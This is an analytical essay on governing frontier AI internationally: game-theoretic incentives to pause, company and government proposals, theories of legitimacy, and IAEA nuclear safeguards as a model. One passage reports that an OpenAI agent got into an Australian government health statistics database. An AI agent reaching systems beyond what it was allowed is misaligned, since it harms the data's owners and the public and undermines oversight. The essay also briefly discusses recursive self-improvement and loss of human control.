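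A developer that always holds back receives *R* in every round, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *d*). One that cheats receives *T* once and *P* from then on, or *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *T* = 5, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A developer that cares half as much about the next round as about this one will only just keep its word. If *T*, the payoff from cheating, rises to 20, the threshold becomes 17/19, or about 0.89.

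The weight on the future depends on both the developer's patience and how likely it thinks future rounds are to happen. Even a perfectly patient developer would cheat for a gain of 20 if it thought the arrangement had more than about a 10.5 per cent chance of collapsing anyway before each new round. A change of president or the arrival of a new competitor could easily make the chance that high.

Slow detection raises the threshold further. If the cheater collects *T* for two rounds before anyone notices, the required weight is the square root of the earlier figure, so it rises from 0.5 to 0.71 when *T* is 5, and from 0.89 to 0.95 when *T* is 20. This suggests that a pause would hold better as a series of one-month promises, each renewed after a check, than as a two-year promise with one inspection at the end. A developer could secretly gain less from any single violation, and others would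 respond sooner.

All of this assumes that a rival can still punish the cheater. But a developer whose AI systems can build better systems might pull so far ahead that its rivals' response no longer matters. Suppose cheating gives it a payoff of 5 at once and then a 10 per cent chance of a permanent victory worth 20 in every later round. The weight it must place on the future for restraint to be the better choice then rises from 0.5 to about 0.95. Once the chance of victory exceeds 2/19, or about 10.5 per cent, no weight is high enough. Patience normally favours cooperation, but a patient developer also places more value on a permanent victory.

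### Access as the reward for membership

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for making it in states' interest to join an AI body. An International AI Organization would certify states, while national regulators would oversee companies. To be certified, a state would have to adopt the body's minimum standards and show that it could enforce them. The state might, for example, license large training runs, the companies that carry them out and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified states would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export chips to those states.

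This design is meant to give the host state a reason to regulate. Companies that sell AI abroad would lose those markets if their government let its rules lapse. National regulators would do most of the inspecting, which should reassure governments that fear foreign inspectors will steal their companies' secrets. Poorer states could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them instead of building their own expert agency. Trager and colleagues also want an international body to share safe AI technology with members.

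Shared monitoring and technology are benefits of membership. A country that already exports AI also faces a threat, since it could lose access to members' markets if it stays out, though Trager and colleagues present market access as another benefit.

Trager and colleagues propose a clever answer to weak enforcement. Punishing a treaty violator normally takes political will, and every state would prefer that another state do it. Under their plan, a state could keep its own certificate only by writing restrictions on trade with uncertified states into its law. Members would then punish an uncertified state by default and would need political effort to stop. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key market left, others might follow, and the stricter version of the agreement could unravel. The United States is the most obvious market whose exit could do this. The plan also covers only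 civilian AI, so a government could sign up and still race ahead through a military project.

Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed rewarding compliance with access to the models themselves. In a *Financial Times* article on 1 July 2026, he called for a US-led forum that would set standards, assess capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He had suggested the idea two weeks earlier at a G7 lunch in France. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters afterwards that the hope was for standards to lead to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", Semafor reported. Washington had cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models only days before the lunch, which gave the leaders there a new reason to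 value a promise of continued access.

Access to models is a good reward for a country that has none of its own. It would give France or Kenya a reason to follow the forum's rules on security or misuse. OpenAI, which already has its models, and the United States, which would lead the forum, would have much less reason to follow them. China probably would not be offered access, since Lehane spoke of a forum for "democratic countries".

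A leading developer could benefit from restraints on its competitors. Altman wrote that the forum could govern the labs and guard against commercial pressures that lead to "unsafe racing". But a company will value that protection only if it believes the forum can tell whether its rivals comply. As SiliconANGLE observes, outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre, and enforcement remains the open question in Altman's plan.

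### Promises to slow down together

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that the company would expect to hold back if there were a way to check what others were doing and its leading rivals "also did so in a verifiable manner". It reported that Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its own systems. It warned that AI might eventually design its own successors without human help, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that people might then lose control of it.

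Anthropic describes an assurance problem. It would rather stop than race, but doesn't want to stop alone. It argues that a pause by one lab would change which company was ahead and accomplish little else. It wants several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreed rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

A few lines later, the same document describes something closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic writes that the incentive to "defect quietly is enormous" because a developer that carries on while others pause "could inherit the lead". Training runs are also easier to hide than missile silos. If Anthropic is right about this incentive, mutual inspection must not only reassure developers but also catch a cheater before its secret lead becomes decisive, and the others must then be able to catch up.

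A conditional promise also requires little of a company until somebody meets the condition. Anthropic had raised $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $965 billion, and filed confidentially to sell shares to the public in the same week as its statement. Quartz, which reports these figures, also cites a Bloomberg report that the company had retreated from an earlier internal pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous. Anthropic attributed that decision to a political climate that had come to put national competitiveness ahead of caution. A company that broke a unilateral promise under competitive pressure might well keep a mutual one, since it would face less pressure. But Anthropic's record gives rivals a reason to ask for more than its word, which is how reputation works in Guzman's theory.

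On 28 July, employees of several competing companies made a related request in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

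Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counts 1,224 signatures and reproduces an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's, including DeepMind. Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing. Senior people signed at higher rates than these averages, but most employees of the three companies did not sign.

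The next day Altman said that pacing AI as models became more capable was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That can be true even if every company wants to cheat, because mutual restraint is better for everyone than mutual racing in both an assurance problem and a prisoner's dilemma. The statement is good evidence that many insiders would prefer a slower race, but it is no evidence of how they would behave if their rivals stopped first.

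The signatories also disagree about what they want. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would prefer the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he believes a planned approach would be better than a panicked one.

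Keohane distinguishes between creating an institution and maintaining one. A body that had supervised several short pauses could offer its members trusted inspectors and a record of who had kept their promises. No such body exists, so the first pause would have to begin without these benefits, which might sustain later pauses. In September, five American state legislators said that governments were likely to move too slowly, and urged the labs to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves, with third parties to verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). However, competition law might restrict such an agreement, and a deal among American labs would not bind Chinese ones.

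### An actor that expects to win

The case for self-interest is weakest when someone thinks the race is nearly over. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". He also said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Reliable inspection of Chinese data centres might change the US government's mind if it refuses to pause only because it expects China to continue. But if being ahead matters more to it than anything else, a verified Chinese pause would be an opportunity to win.

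The formula does not favor restraint when an actor believes that nothing matters except winning, because even a small chance of victory is then worth more to it than years of mutual restraint. This belief is enough to make a government cheat, or to make its rivals expect cheating and move first, even if the government is wrong about its chances.

Fear of the technology itself reduces the temptation to cheat. Suppose that whenever anyone races, there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves each developer with a payoff of −20. In the prisoner's dilemma with *T* = 5, cheating is now worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20, or 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. The developers then have an assurance problem, which good inspections could solve. But if successful cheating is worth 20, the chance of disaster has to exceed 42.5 per cent before the temptation disappears.

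Some people inside the labs think the risk is high enough to matter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10 per cent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that for anyone who had grasped the stakes, "racing forward at all costs seems absurd". A cost of 20 is far too low for human extinction, and anyone who counts the deaths properly will want to stop at a much smaller risk. But a company cannot lose more money than it is worth, and its directors may think that a rival would cause the same disaster if they held back.

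Whether restraint serves a developer's interests depends heavily on how dangerous its leaders believe AI is, and leaders disagree about this. An oversight body that produced convincing evidence of danger could change the calculation without offering rewards or making threats. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* doubts that the race can slow down and describes Anthropic's proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control. That complexity would be less of an obstacle if both governments feared the technology more than they feared each other.

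A country or company in second place also has a reason to refuse a freeze, because accepting one would mean giving up its chance to overtake the leader. The best time for a bargain is probably before anyone feels close to victory, when the ranking is still uncertain and everyone has reason to fear losing. That supports the signatories' request to build the tools before anyone needs them. It also means that each new breakthrough may make an agreement more urgent but harder to reach.

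### Rules that suit the incumbents

Leading companies may ask for rules because rules would hurt their competitors more. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complicated certification process, while start-ups and developers of freely available models would struggle. If certification cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.04 per cent of revenue from a company earning $50 billion and 40 per cent from one earning $50 million.

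Calls for a pause have also raised suspicions of self-interest. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic made its appeal soon after filing for a share sale. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* says competitors may see the proposal as a rival's attempt to set the terms, and observes that a lab proposing a pause keeps building until others agree to it.

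Altman replies that companies should not be writing the rules. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes Altman's *Financial Times* article as saying that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". Companies can still influence those representatives. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who signed the call for a pacing framework, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

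A selfish motive does not make a rule bad. If the rule applies only to the few models capable of causing a catastrophe, most start-ups will never have to pay for certification. This view also relies on self-interest to make companies comply, so its supporters can hardly object to it. But incumbents would have the same motive to keep the rules shallow. They would gladly follow standards that they already met and that newcomers could not afford, and the body would record high compliance while doing little to reduce the danger.

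It therefore matters who writes the standards. Trager and colleagues regard industry capture as a constant risk for standards bodies. They cite the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, as a body designed to resist capture by giving environmental, social and economic members equal voting power in its assembly. But they also suggest giving more say to the states with the most advanced AI industries, because those states might otherwise stay out. The IAEA similarly reserves board seats for countries with the most advanced nuclear technology. This arrangement would give the states that an AI body most needs to restrain the most influence over how strict it is.

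Supporting a rule that would set a company back would be better evidence of its sincerity than another call for regulation. One example is an audit requirement that would delay its best model, especially if a rival could release a weaker one in the meantime. OpenAI's reported lobbying against mandatory audits is therefore stronger evidence of its motives than its endorsement of a future pacing mechanism, which has not yet delayed its work.

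## The case for legitimacy

OpenAI could lobby against an audit rule, lose, and then obey the rule because it accepts that legislators had the right to make it. Within countries, governments routinely leave office after losing elections, and companies pay damages they think a court was wrong to award. Advocates of legitimacy hope that an international body could earn similar acceptance. A developer would then delay a launch on the body's order even if it thought the inspectors were mistaken, and the body could rely less on threats and rewards.

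The deterrence condition gives an idea of the saving. The company in the first example stood to gain $50 million by releasing early and faced an expected fine of $40 million, so it released. Suppose its managers would also give up *L* dollars rather than defy a body whose authority they accept. The company now waits when

*p* × *F* + *L* > *G*.

An *L* of just over $10 million is enough, without a larger fine or better detection, but it would make almost no difference to a release worth $5 billion. Hurd would probably object to pricing the belief at all, since an actor that has internalised a rule no longer sees its interests in the same way. But the calculation suggests legitimacy can be useful even where it is too weak to outweigh large gains by itself.

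Hurd also argues that coercion uses up goodwill, because each threat causes resentment and makes the target less likely to comply without a threat next time. Coercion works especially badly when a task needs initiative, as AI inspection does. Inspectors can demand a model, but they can't easily demand that an engineer mention the odd behaviour she noticed last month. In Hurd's account, legitimacy takes more resources than coercion in the short run but fewer in the long run. This is a drawback for an AI body, which might have to give its most important order in its first year.

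### Why people in Chicago obeyed the law

The best-known evidence that legitimacy affects behaviour concerns ordinary people and minor offences. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 randomly chosen Chicago residents by telephone in 1984 for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), then interviewed 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they committed six offences, including speeding, littering, drunk driving and shoplifting. He also asked how likely they thought they were to get caught, whether they considered these offences wrong, what their friends and family would think, and whether they felt obliged to obey the police and courts.

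People who saw the authorities as more legitimate obeyed the law more, even after Tyler allowed for the other factors. The perceived risk of getting caught had little effect of its own. Personal morality had a larger effect than legitimacy, which is unsurprising for an offence like shoplifting. Tyler interviewed the same people twice, so he could also see how dealing with the police or courts between interviews changed their views. Fair treatment raised perceived legitimacy more than a favourable result did.

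Tyler's respondents took fair treatment to mean things like honesty, politeness, a lack of bias and a chance to correct mistakes. They also valued a chance to put their case, even when it didn't change the decision, as long as they believed the official had considered it. Anthropic made a similar complaint about unfair treatment when it objected to how the US government issued its order of June 2026. An AI oversight body could address such a complaint with little effort by giving reasons, hearing the developer and allowing an appeal.

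Tyler's study relies on people's reports of their own lawbreaking, and law-abiding people may simply think better of the police. Later experiments partly address that worry by showing that people cooperate more under an enforcer they elected than under one imposed on them. Applying the result to companies is harder to justify. Drivers who obey the speed limit out of respect for the police lose a few minutes, but a chief executive who complies with an inspector for the same reason may have to explain poor quarterly results to shareholders. The Chicagoans in Tyler's study had also lived under their courts for years, whereas developers have no experience of an international AI body.

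### Clear rules and deserving institutions

The international lawyer Thomas Franck made a similar argument about states in *The Power of Legitimacy among Nations* (1990). One of his examples is from the 1980s, when the US Defense Department wanted to intercept a ship carrying Chinese-made missiles to Iran, where they would threaten shipping in the Persian Gulf. The State Department objected that seizing the ship would be an act of war under the rules of war and neutrality. The US Navy could easily have stopped the ship, but it let it pass. Franck sees this as respect for the rules, though some officials may just have wanted to avoid a war with Iran.

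Franck thinks states feel more bound by a rule if it has four properties. Its text is clear about what it requires. It treats like cases alike, and any exceptions follow a principle. It has a visible sign of authority, such as a ceremony or a long history. And it comes from a process that states already accept as the proper way to make rules.

The first property causes trouble for AI. A ban on training runs above a fixed amount of computing power is clear, but it would catch some harmless large models and miss some dangerous small ones. Franck calls such a simple rule an "idiot rule". A ban on models that pose an "unacceptable risk" would fit the danger better, but developers would argue about every case. Franck's solution is to pair a complicated rule with an interpreter whom everyone trusts. But an interpreter can lose that trust. The US, for example, complained that WTO judges had exceeded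 their powers. A new AI body might do better to start with crude thresholds and take on harder judgements once it has a track record.

Franck, like Hurd, was describing what makes states obey, but people also call an institution "legitimate" when they mean that it deserves obedience. *The Concept of Legitimacy and International Law* (Thomas 2013) separates legal, moral and social legitimacy, the last of which is close to perceived legitimacy. An independent commission found NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo "illegal but legitimate", which makes sense only if the two adjectives refer to different standards.

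The philosopher Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, the author of *After Hegemony*, proposed a moral standard in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They reject the view that the consent of states is sufficient, because many governments don't represent their people. They also think it unrealistic to require a global democracy. Their alternative has several parts, each of which would demand something of an AI body:

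| Standard | What it requires | For an AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic consent | Democratic states continue to agree to the institution | Elected governments can review their membership |
| Minimal moral acceptability | It does not persist in serious injustice, such as violating basic human rights | It does not help governments spy on critics |
| Comparative benefit | It does better than feasible alternatives | It reduces risk more than national regulators would alone |
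| Integrity | Its conduct matches its stated goals and procedures | It applies release rules to its most powerful members |
| Openness to challenge | Outsiders can get the information they need to criticise and correct it | It publishes test methods and reasons for its orders |

Publishing test methods could help developers train models to pass the tests, and publishing the reasons for an order might reveal a dangerous capability, so the body would have to let some outsiders check its work in confidence. The consent standard is also deliberately one-sided. A body could meet it without China, and the Chinese government would have no reason to be persuaded by a body having met it.

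### When a lab should defer to people who know less

Developers can reply that they understand their models better than any inspector. The philosopher Joseph Raz took this kind of objection seriously in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that an authority normally has a claim to obedience if people would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its orders than by judging for themselves. The order then replaces their own weighing of the case, so someone who obeys only after checking that the order is right isn't treating it as an order.

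Raz accepts that this makes authority vary from person to person. He suggests that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, although most other people are. A frontier lab seems to be in much the same position as the pharmacologist. But knowledge is only one thing that can make an authority worth following. An authority may also be less biased, or able to coordinate people who would fail if they acted separately.

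Bias can outweigh a large advantage in knowledge. Suppose a lab builds 100 models, ten of them dangerous. The lab is keen to launch, so it releases four of the dangerous models, and it mistakenly delays two safe ones. Inspectors who understand the models less well would delay 18 safe ones, but because they have no revenue at stake, they would release only two dangerous ones. The lab is right about 94 models and the inspectors about 80. If delaying a safe model does one unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one does 20, the lab's mistakes do 82 units of harm (4 × 20 + 2) and the inspectors' do 58 (2 × 20 + 18). The inspectors are the better judges whenever releasing a dangerous model is more than eight times as harmful as delaying a safe one.

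The lab can do better still, because it doesn't have to release a model just because the inspectors cleared it. If it releases only the models that both it and the inspectors think are safe, and the two make their mistakes independently, the expected loss falls to about 36 units. The inspectors can therefore help without knowing the models better than the lab does, as long as they catch dangerous models that the lab would miss. They will catch fewer of those if the lab supplies all their information.

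Raz counts only the reasons that actually apply to the lab, including the reason not to endanger strangers, whether or not its managers care about it. Managers who consider only revenue might think a dangerous release is no worse than three or four delays, and would see no case for deferring.

Coordination gives the lab a second reason to defer. A lab that would gladly stop if its rivals stopped can't make them do so by studying its own model more carefully, but an oversight body might by giving every lab the same order. The body would also see incidents at several companies, while each lab mostly sees its own.

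These arguments support deferring to some orders much more than others. A lab has good reason to defer on whether and when to release a model, where its money is at stake and its rivals' behaviour matters, but little reason to defer on how to repair a flaw in the training process, which its engineers probably understand best. The arguments also fail if the inspectors are incompetent or take instructions from a rival government, and they persuade only labs that can believe they are biased. An oversight body could help by publishing, after enough time has passed, how often its warnings and the labs' assurances had turned out to be right.

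### What surveys of international bodies show

Researchers have measured confidence in international organisations much more often than deference to them. *Citizens, Elites, and the Legitimacy of Global Governance* (Dellmuth, Scholte and colleagues, 2022) compares elites with the general public, using surveys of both groups in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States about bodies such as the UN, the WTO and the World Health Organization. The elites, who included politicians, officials, business leaders, journalists, researchers and activists, had more confidence in the organisations on average than the public did. Differences in social and economic position, political values, attachment to the wider world and trust in domestic institutions explained part of the gap.

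That last factor suggests that people judge distant organisations partly by how they feel about institutions closer to home. An AI body could run its hearings perfectly and still be distrusted because citizens distrust their own government. In *Legitimacy Politics* (2023), Dellmuth and Tallberg also describe their experiments on how messages from elites change public opinion of international organisations. Messages from governments and civil society groups tended to have more influence than messages from the organisations themselves. If a US president called an AI body illegitimate, the body's own statements probably couldn't fully repair the damage.

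However, low confidence in an organisation might not weaken it. *Global Legitimacy Crises* (Sommerer, Agné and colleagues, 2022) uses media reports of public challenges to identify crises at 32 international organisations between 1985 and 2020, then examines what happened to the organisations' resources, institutions and ability to make decisions. Some crises did damage, but others were followed by growth, because criticism can push members to reform an organisation or give it more to do. The effect depended on who the critics were and how the organisation worked. The book's more detailed studies of the WTO and the UN climate convention found both kinds of consequence.

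This counts against any simple claim that a body loses its power when people stop believing in it, but less against the claim that belief produces deference, since an organisation can gain staff and money while members ignore its rulings. Media criticism is also an imperfect measure of belief. People may protest against an organisation because they expect governments to obey it.

### Obedience as its own explanation

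Theories of legitimacy can easily become circular. Franck defines legitimacy partly as a quality of a rule that pulls states towards compliance. If compliance is the only evidence of that quality, then saying that states obeyed a rule because it was legitimate means little more than saying that something made them obey. Anyone could likewise explain a violation by saying that the rule must have lacked legitimacy.

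Even careful case studies have trouble separating the effect of legitimacy from other causes. Hurd later applied his theory to the UN Security Council in a book, *After Anarchy*. In a review, Wong (2008) admired the theory but thought the cases did not establish it. Hurd argued that Libya weakened the sanctions against it by persuading other states that the sanctions were illegitimate, but support for economic sanctions tends to fade over time anyway. Small states may have backed the new UN in 1945 because they found the idea legitimate, or because they badly wanted some kind of international body after the war.

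According to Thomas, critics such as the lawyer James Crawford complain that people use "legitimate" loosely and strategically. For example, a company that dislikes an order can call it illegitimate without having thought about who should decide.

To avoid circular reasoning, a researcher has to measure belief in a body's legitimacy separately from obedience to it. Tyler asked people both whether they felt obliged to obey the law and how often they broke it. For an AI body, a researcher could ask officials and managers every year whether the body has the right to delay a release, and then wait for it to issue some expensive orders. If those who had answered yes complied more often than others who faced the same fines and stood to lose as much, legitimacy would be a reasonable explanation. A change in procedure would offer another test. If the body introduced appeals without changing its penalties,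 better compliance with expensive orders would count in favour of Tyler's theory, and no change would count against it.

Neither test would be perfect. Managers who already planned to comply might say they believed in the body, and an appeals process might improve compliance by removing the worst orders. But the theory could fail these tests, which would be impossible if compliance were the only evidence.

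### Whose belief matters

The groups that would have to accept an international AI body want different things from it. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its AI dialogue in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues note that only governments ranked capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. A body that spent its whole budget on testing frontier models could win over researchers but disappoint most of its member governments.

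For an order to delay a release in California, whether the US government sees the oversight body as legitimate matters most. The government sees some benefit in coordinating with allies against security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). But better procedures would do little to meet its objection to global governance, because it objects to central authority as such, not to how fairly that authority is exercised.

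Executives seem more open to an outside judge, as long as it is American. Axios compares the plans that three of them published in the summer of 2026. Dario Amodei wants a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that can block releases from the day it opens. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, starting with voluntary reviews. Sam Altman wants the US-led international forum. All three accept independent testing and want the United States to set the terms. They would probably find it easier to accept rulings from a body they had helped to design, but none of them has yet had to accept a ruling that blocked a launch.

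Research staff have no formal say, but they know whether the model given to inspectors is the real one. They may warn the oversight body about a manager who is hiding something if they respect it, or help the manager if they see the body as a tool of a foreign government. The employees who signed the July statement on pacing AI are the most likely to cooperate, though they were a minority at every large lab.

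The public's belief that an oversight body is legitimate works more slowly, through elections and what politicians think voters will tolerate. But public consent has a moral importance that the belief of a few executives lacks. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, complained in September that "a handful of men have almost unlimited power over AI", according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). If only those men regarded an oversight body as legitimate, it might receive a good deal of deference that it didn't deserve.

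### Rival claims to be the right forum

Even people who agree that the world needs an oversight body disagree about which countries should run it. American executives mostly want a group of democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* quotes Hassabis calling for a US-led standards body working with "the international democratic community". At the G7 lunch in June, Amodei suggested cooperation on access to frontier models and a chip trade that would exclude China, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. PYMNTS reads the plan as shutting China out of the coalition altogether, and calls the result "a kind of NATO for AI".

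Such a group would do well on democratic consent and would include the state with the most power over developers. But the United States would be setting rules for an industry it dominates, and China would see them as a rival's rules. OpenAI has described the membership in different ways. In May, its executive Chris Lehane supported a US-led body that included China, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Five weeks later, after the G7 lunch, he spoke of a forum for democratic countries. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, likened that forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. The comparison fits the May version better, because China belongs to the board.

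China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its 29 founding members, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. The agreement commits the organization to the purposes of the UN Charter and to "extensive consultation", and the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Togo and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

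The organisation's best claim to legitimacy is that it is open to countries that richer ones have left out. In 2024, the UN found that 118 countries took part in none of the major AI governance initiatives and that only seven, all developed, took part in every one (UN DESA, *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*). But several of the new organisation's members are not democracies, so Buchanan and Keohane would give their consent little weight. An American developer would also worry about a headquarters in Shanghai at least as much as a Chinese developer would worry about one in Washington.

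The UN can claim to include everyone, and countries without frontier developers have good reason to want a say. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Australia had no say in how OpenAI tested that agent. Yet equal membership could make a body slow or unable to act. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* considers a similar trade-off for a joint project to build AI with general, human-like abilities. It judges a smaller international project more feasible than a UN-led one and less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council, but also less legitimate and less likely to include China.

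Wide membership doesn't show that a body is independent, because its members may still be under pressure from governments or companies. The UN's scientific panel has members from all five UN regions, and its first report avoided policy recommendations, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in Tech Policy Press that the report does not establish the panel's independence. In September, Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's co-chairs, asked the Security Council for international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, Xinhua reported. He may well be right, but a government that dislikes the advice can now say that the panel has a political agenda.

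The US-China deal on AI incidents bypasses all of these forums by setting up a safety channel between the two governments, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It gives the other 191 UN members no say, and a critic could fault it on most of Buchanan and Keohane's proposed standards. But each government would probably take a warning through that channel more seriously than one from a forum it thinks the other controls.

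## Whether nuclear inspection depends on force

Governments that distrust one another already accept a common nuclear inspector, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into bombs. Belfield's proposed International AI Agency is modeled on it. Most states admit IAEA inspectors without being threatened. But Iraq opened its secret sites only after losing a war, and Iran shut inspectors out of nearly all its plants after Israel and the United States bombed the country.

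### From a declaration to the Security Council

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, recognises five states with nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Every other member promises never to acquire them and must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it keeps this promise. Safeguards are the agency's system of declarations, accounting and inspections for nuclear material.

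A state begins by declaring its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. Under the original rules, it could normally wait to declare a new plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material first arrived there. The current version, modified Code 3.1, requires the state to tell the agency as soon as it decides to build.

Each plant then keeps accounts, and inspectors compare the books with what they find:

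*missing material* = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a fuel plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 400 kg and ships 380 kg, it should have 1,020 kg left. If inspectors measure 1,018 kg, the missing 2 kg could mean theft or an inaccurate scale. Small errors matter more in large plants. If a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used fuel, a measurement error of 1 per cent comes to 80 kg, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also seal containers, leave cameras running and take samples. Japan's government and the agency jointly run a laboratory at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, as the Japanese diplomat Shimizu (2026) told the agency's Board in June.

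The amount of inspection depends partly on how quickly a state could build a bomb. IAEA staff identify the routes a state could take to get weapon material and estimate how long each would take, according to the agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Inspectors concentrate on the fastest routes, especially those involving plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

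If a state's figures don't add up, the IAEA asks for an explanation. It can also request a special inspection of a place the state has not declared, but it has rarely used this power. The director general reports serious problems to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states that votes on whether the state has broken its agreement. The Board can then report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force unless a permanent member vetoes it. The IAEA itself can do little more to penalise a state than withdraw technical help and suspend its membership rights. Its inspectors cannot enter a plant if the government refuses to let them in.

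### Why a plant operator opens the gate

The IAEA's inspection agreements are with governments, not the companies that run power stations, and each government has to write its agreement into national law. Typically, a regulator makes record-keeping, reporting and access for inspectors conditions of a company's operating licence. The company sends accounts of its nuclear material to a national authority, which forwards them to the IAEA. The United States accepts inspections of civilian plants voluntarily, but even there, Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules require a company to admit the inspectors if the IAEA selects its plant.

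A nuclear operator stands to lose far more by refusing inspections than by accepting them. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 per cent of the time and sells electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour earns about $394 million a year, all of which depends on the licence. Inspections take some staff time and may delay refuelling. They don't limit how much electricity the company sells, whereas an order to delay an AI model would interfere with a developer's main business.

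The company also needs fuel. The NPT forbids its members to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover what they supply. Since 1992, the main exporting countries have generally required safeguards on all nuclear material in the buyer's country. A government that expelled the inspectors could therefore leave its power companies without fuel.

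Supplying nuclear fuel only to customers who accept inspection was originally an offer, but it has become more like a threat. The distinction depends on whether the fuel would be available if nobody demanded inspection. From 1946, American law prohibited almost all nuclear cooperation with other countries. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme opened the trade in the 1950s, but there would have been no exports without controls, so early buyers accepted inspection out of self-interest. Today, some commercial suppliers would probably sell to uninspected customers if their governments let them, so withholding fuel is closer to coercion. In both cases, the operator has to choose between accepting inspection and going without the fuel.

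### What nearly every state accepts

The IAEA reported that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. Guinea and Somalia brought comprehensive agreements into force in 2026 (EU 2026), which should bring the total to 193. The agency also reported that its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. The IAEA's Board has found only six states in non-compliance since the agency was founded in 1957: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

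Much of this compliance is shallow, in Downs and colleagues' sense, because a country without a reactor gives up almost nothing by promising not to divert material from one. Of the 191 states, 99 have a small quantities protocol, which suspends many of the usual requirements for countries with little or no nuclear material. Thirteen of these states still use an old version of the protocol, which restricts inspectors so much that the agency no longer draws conclusions about them.

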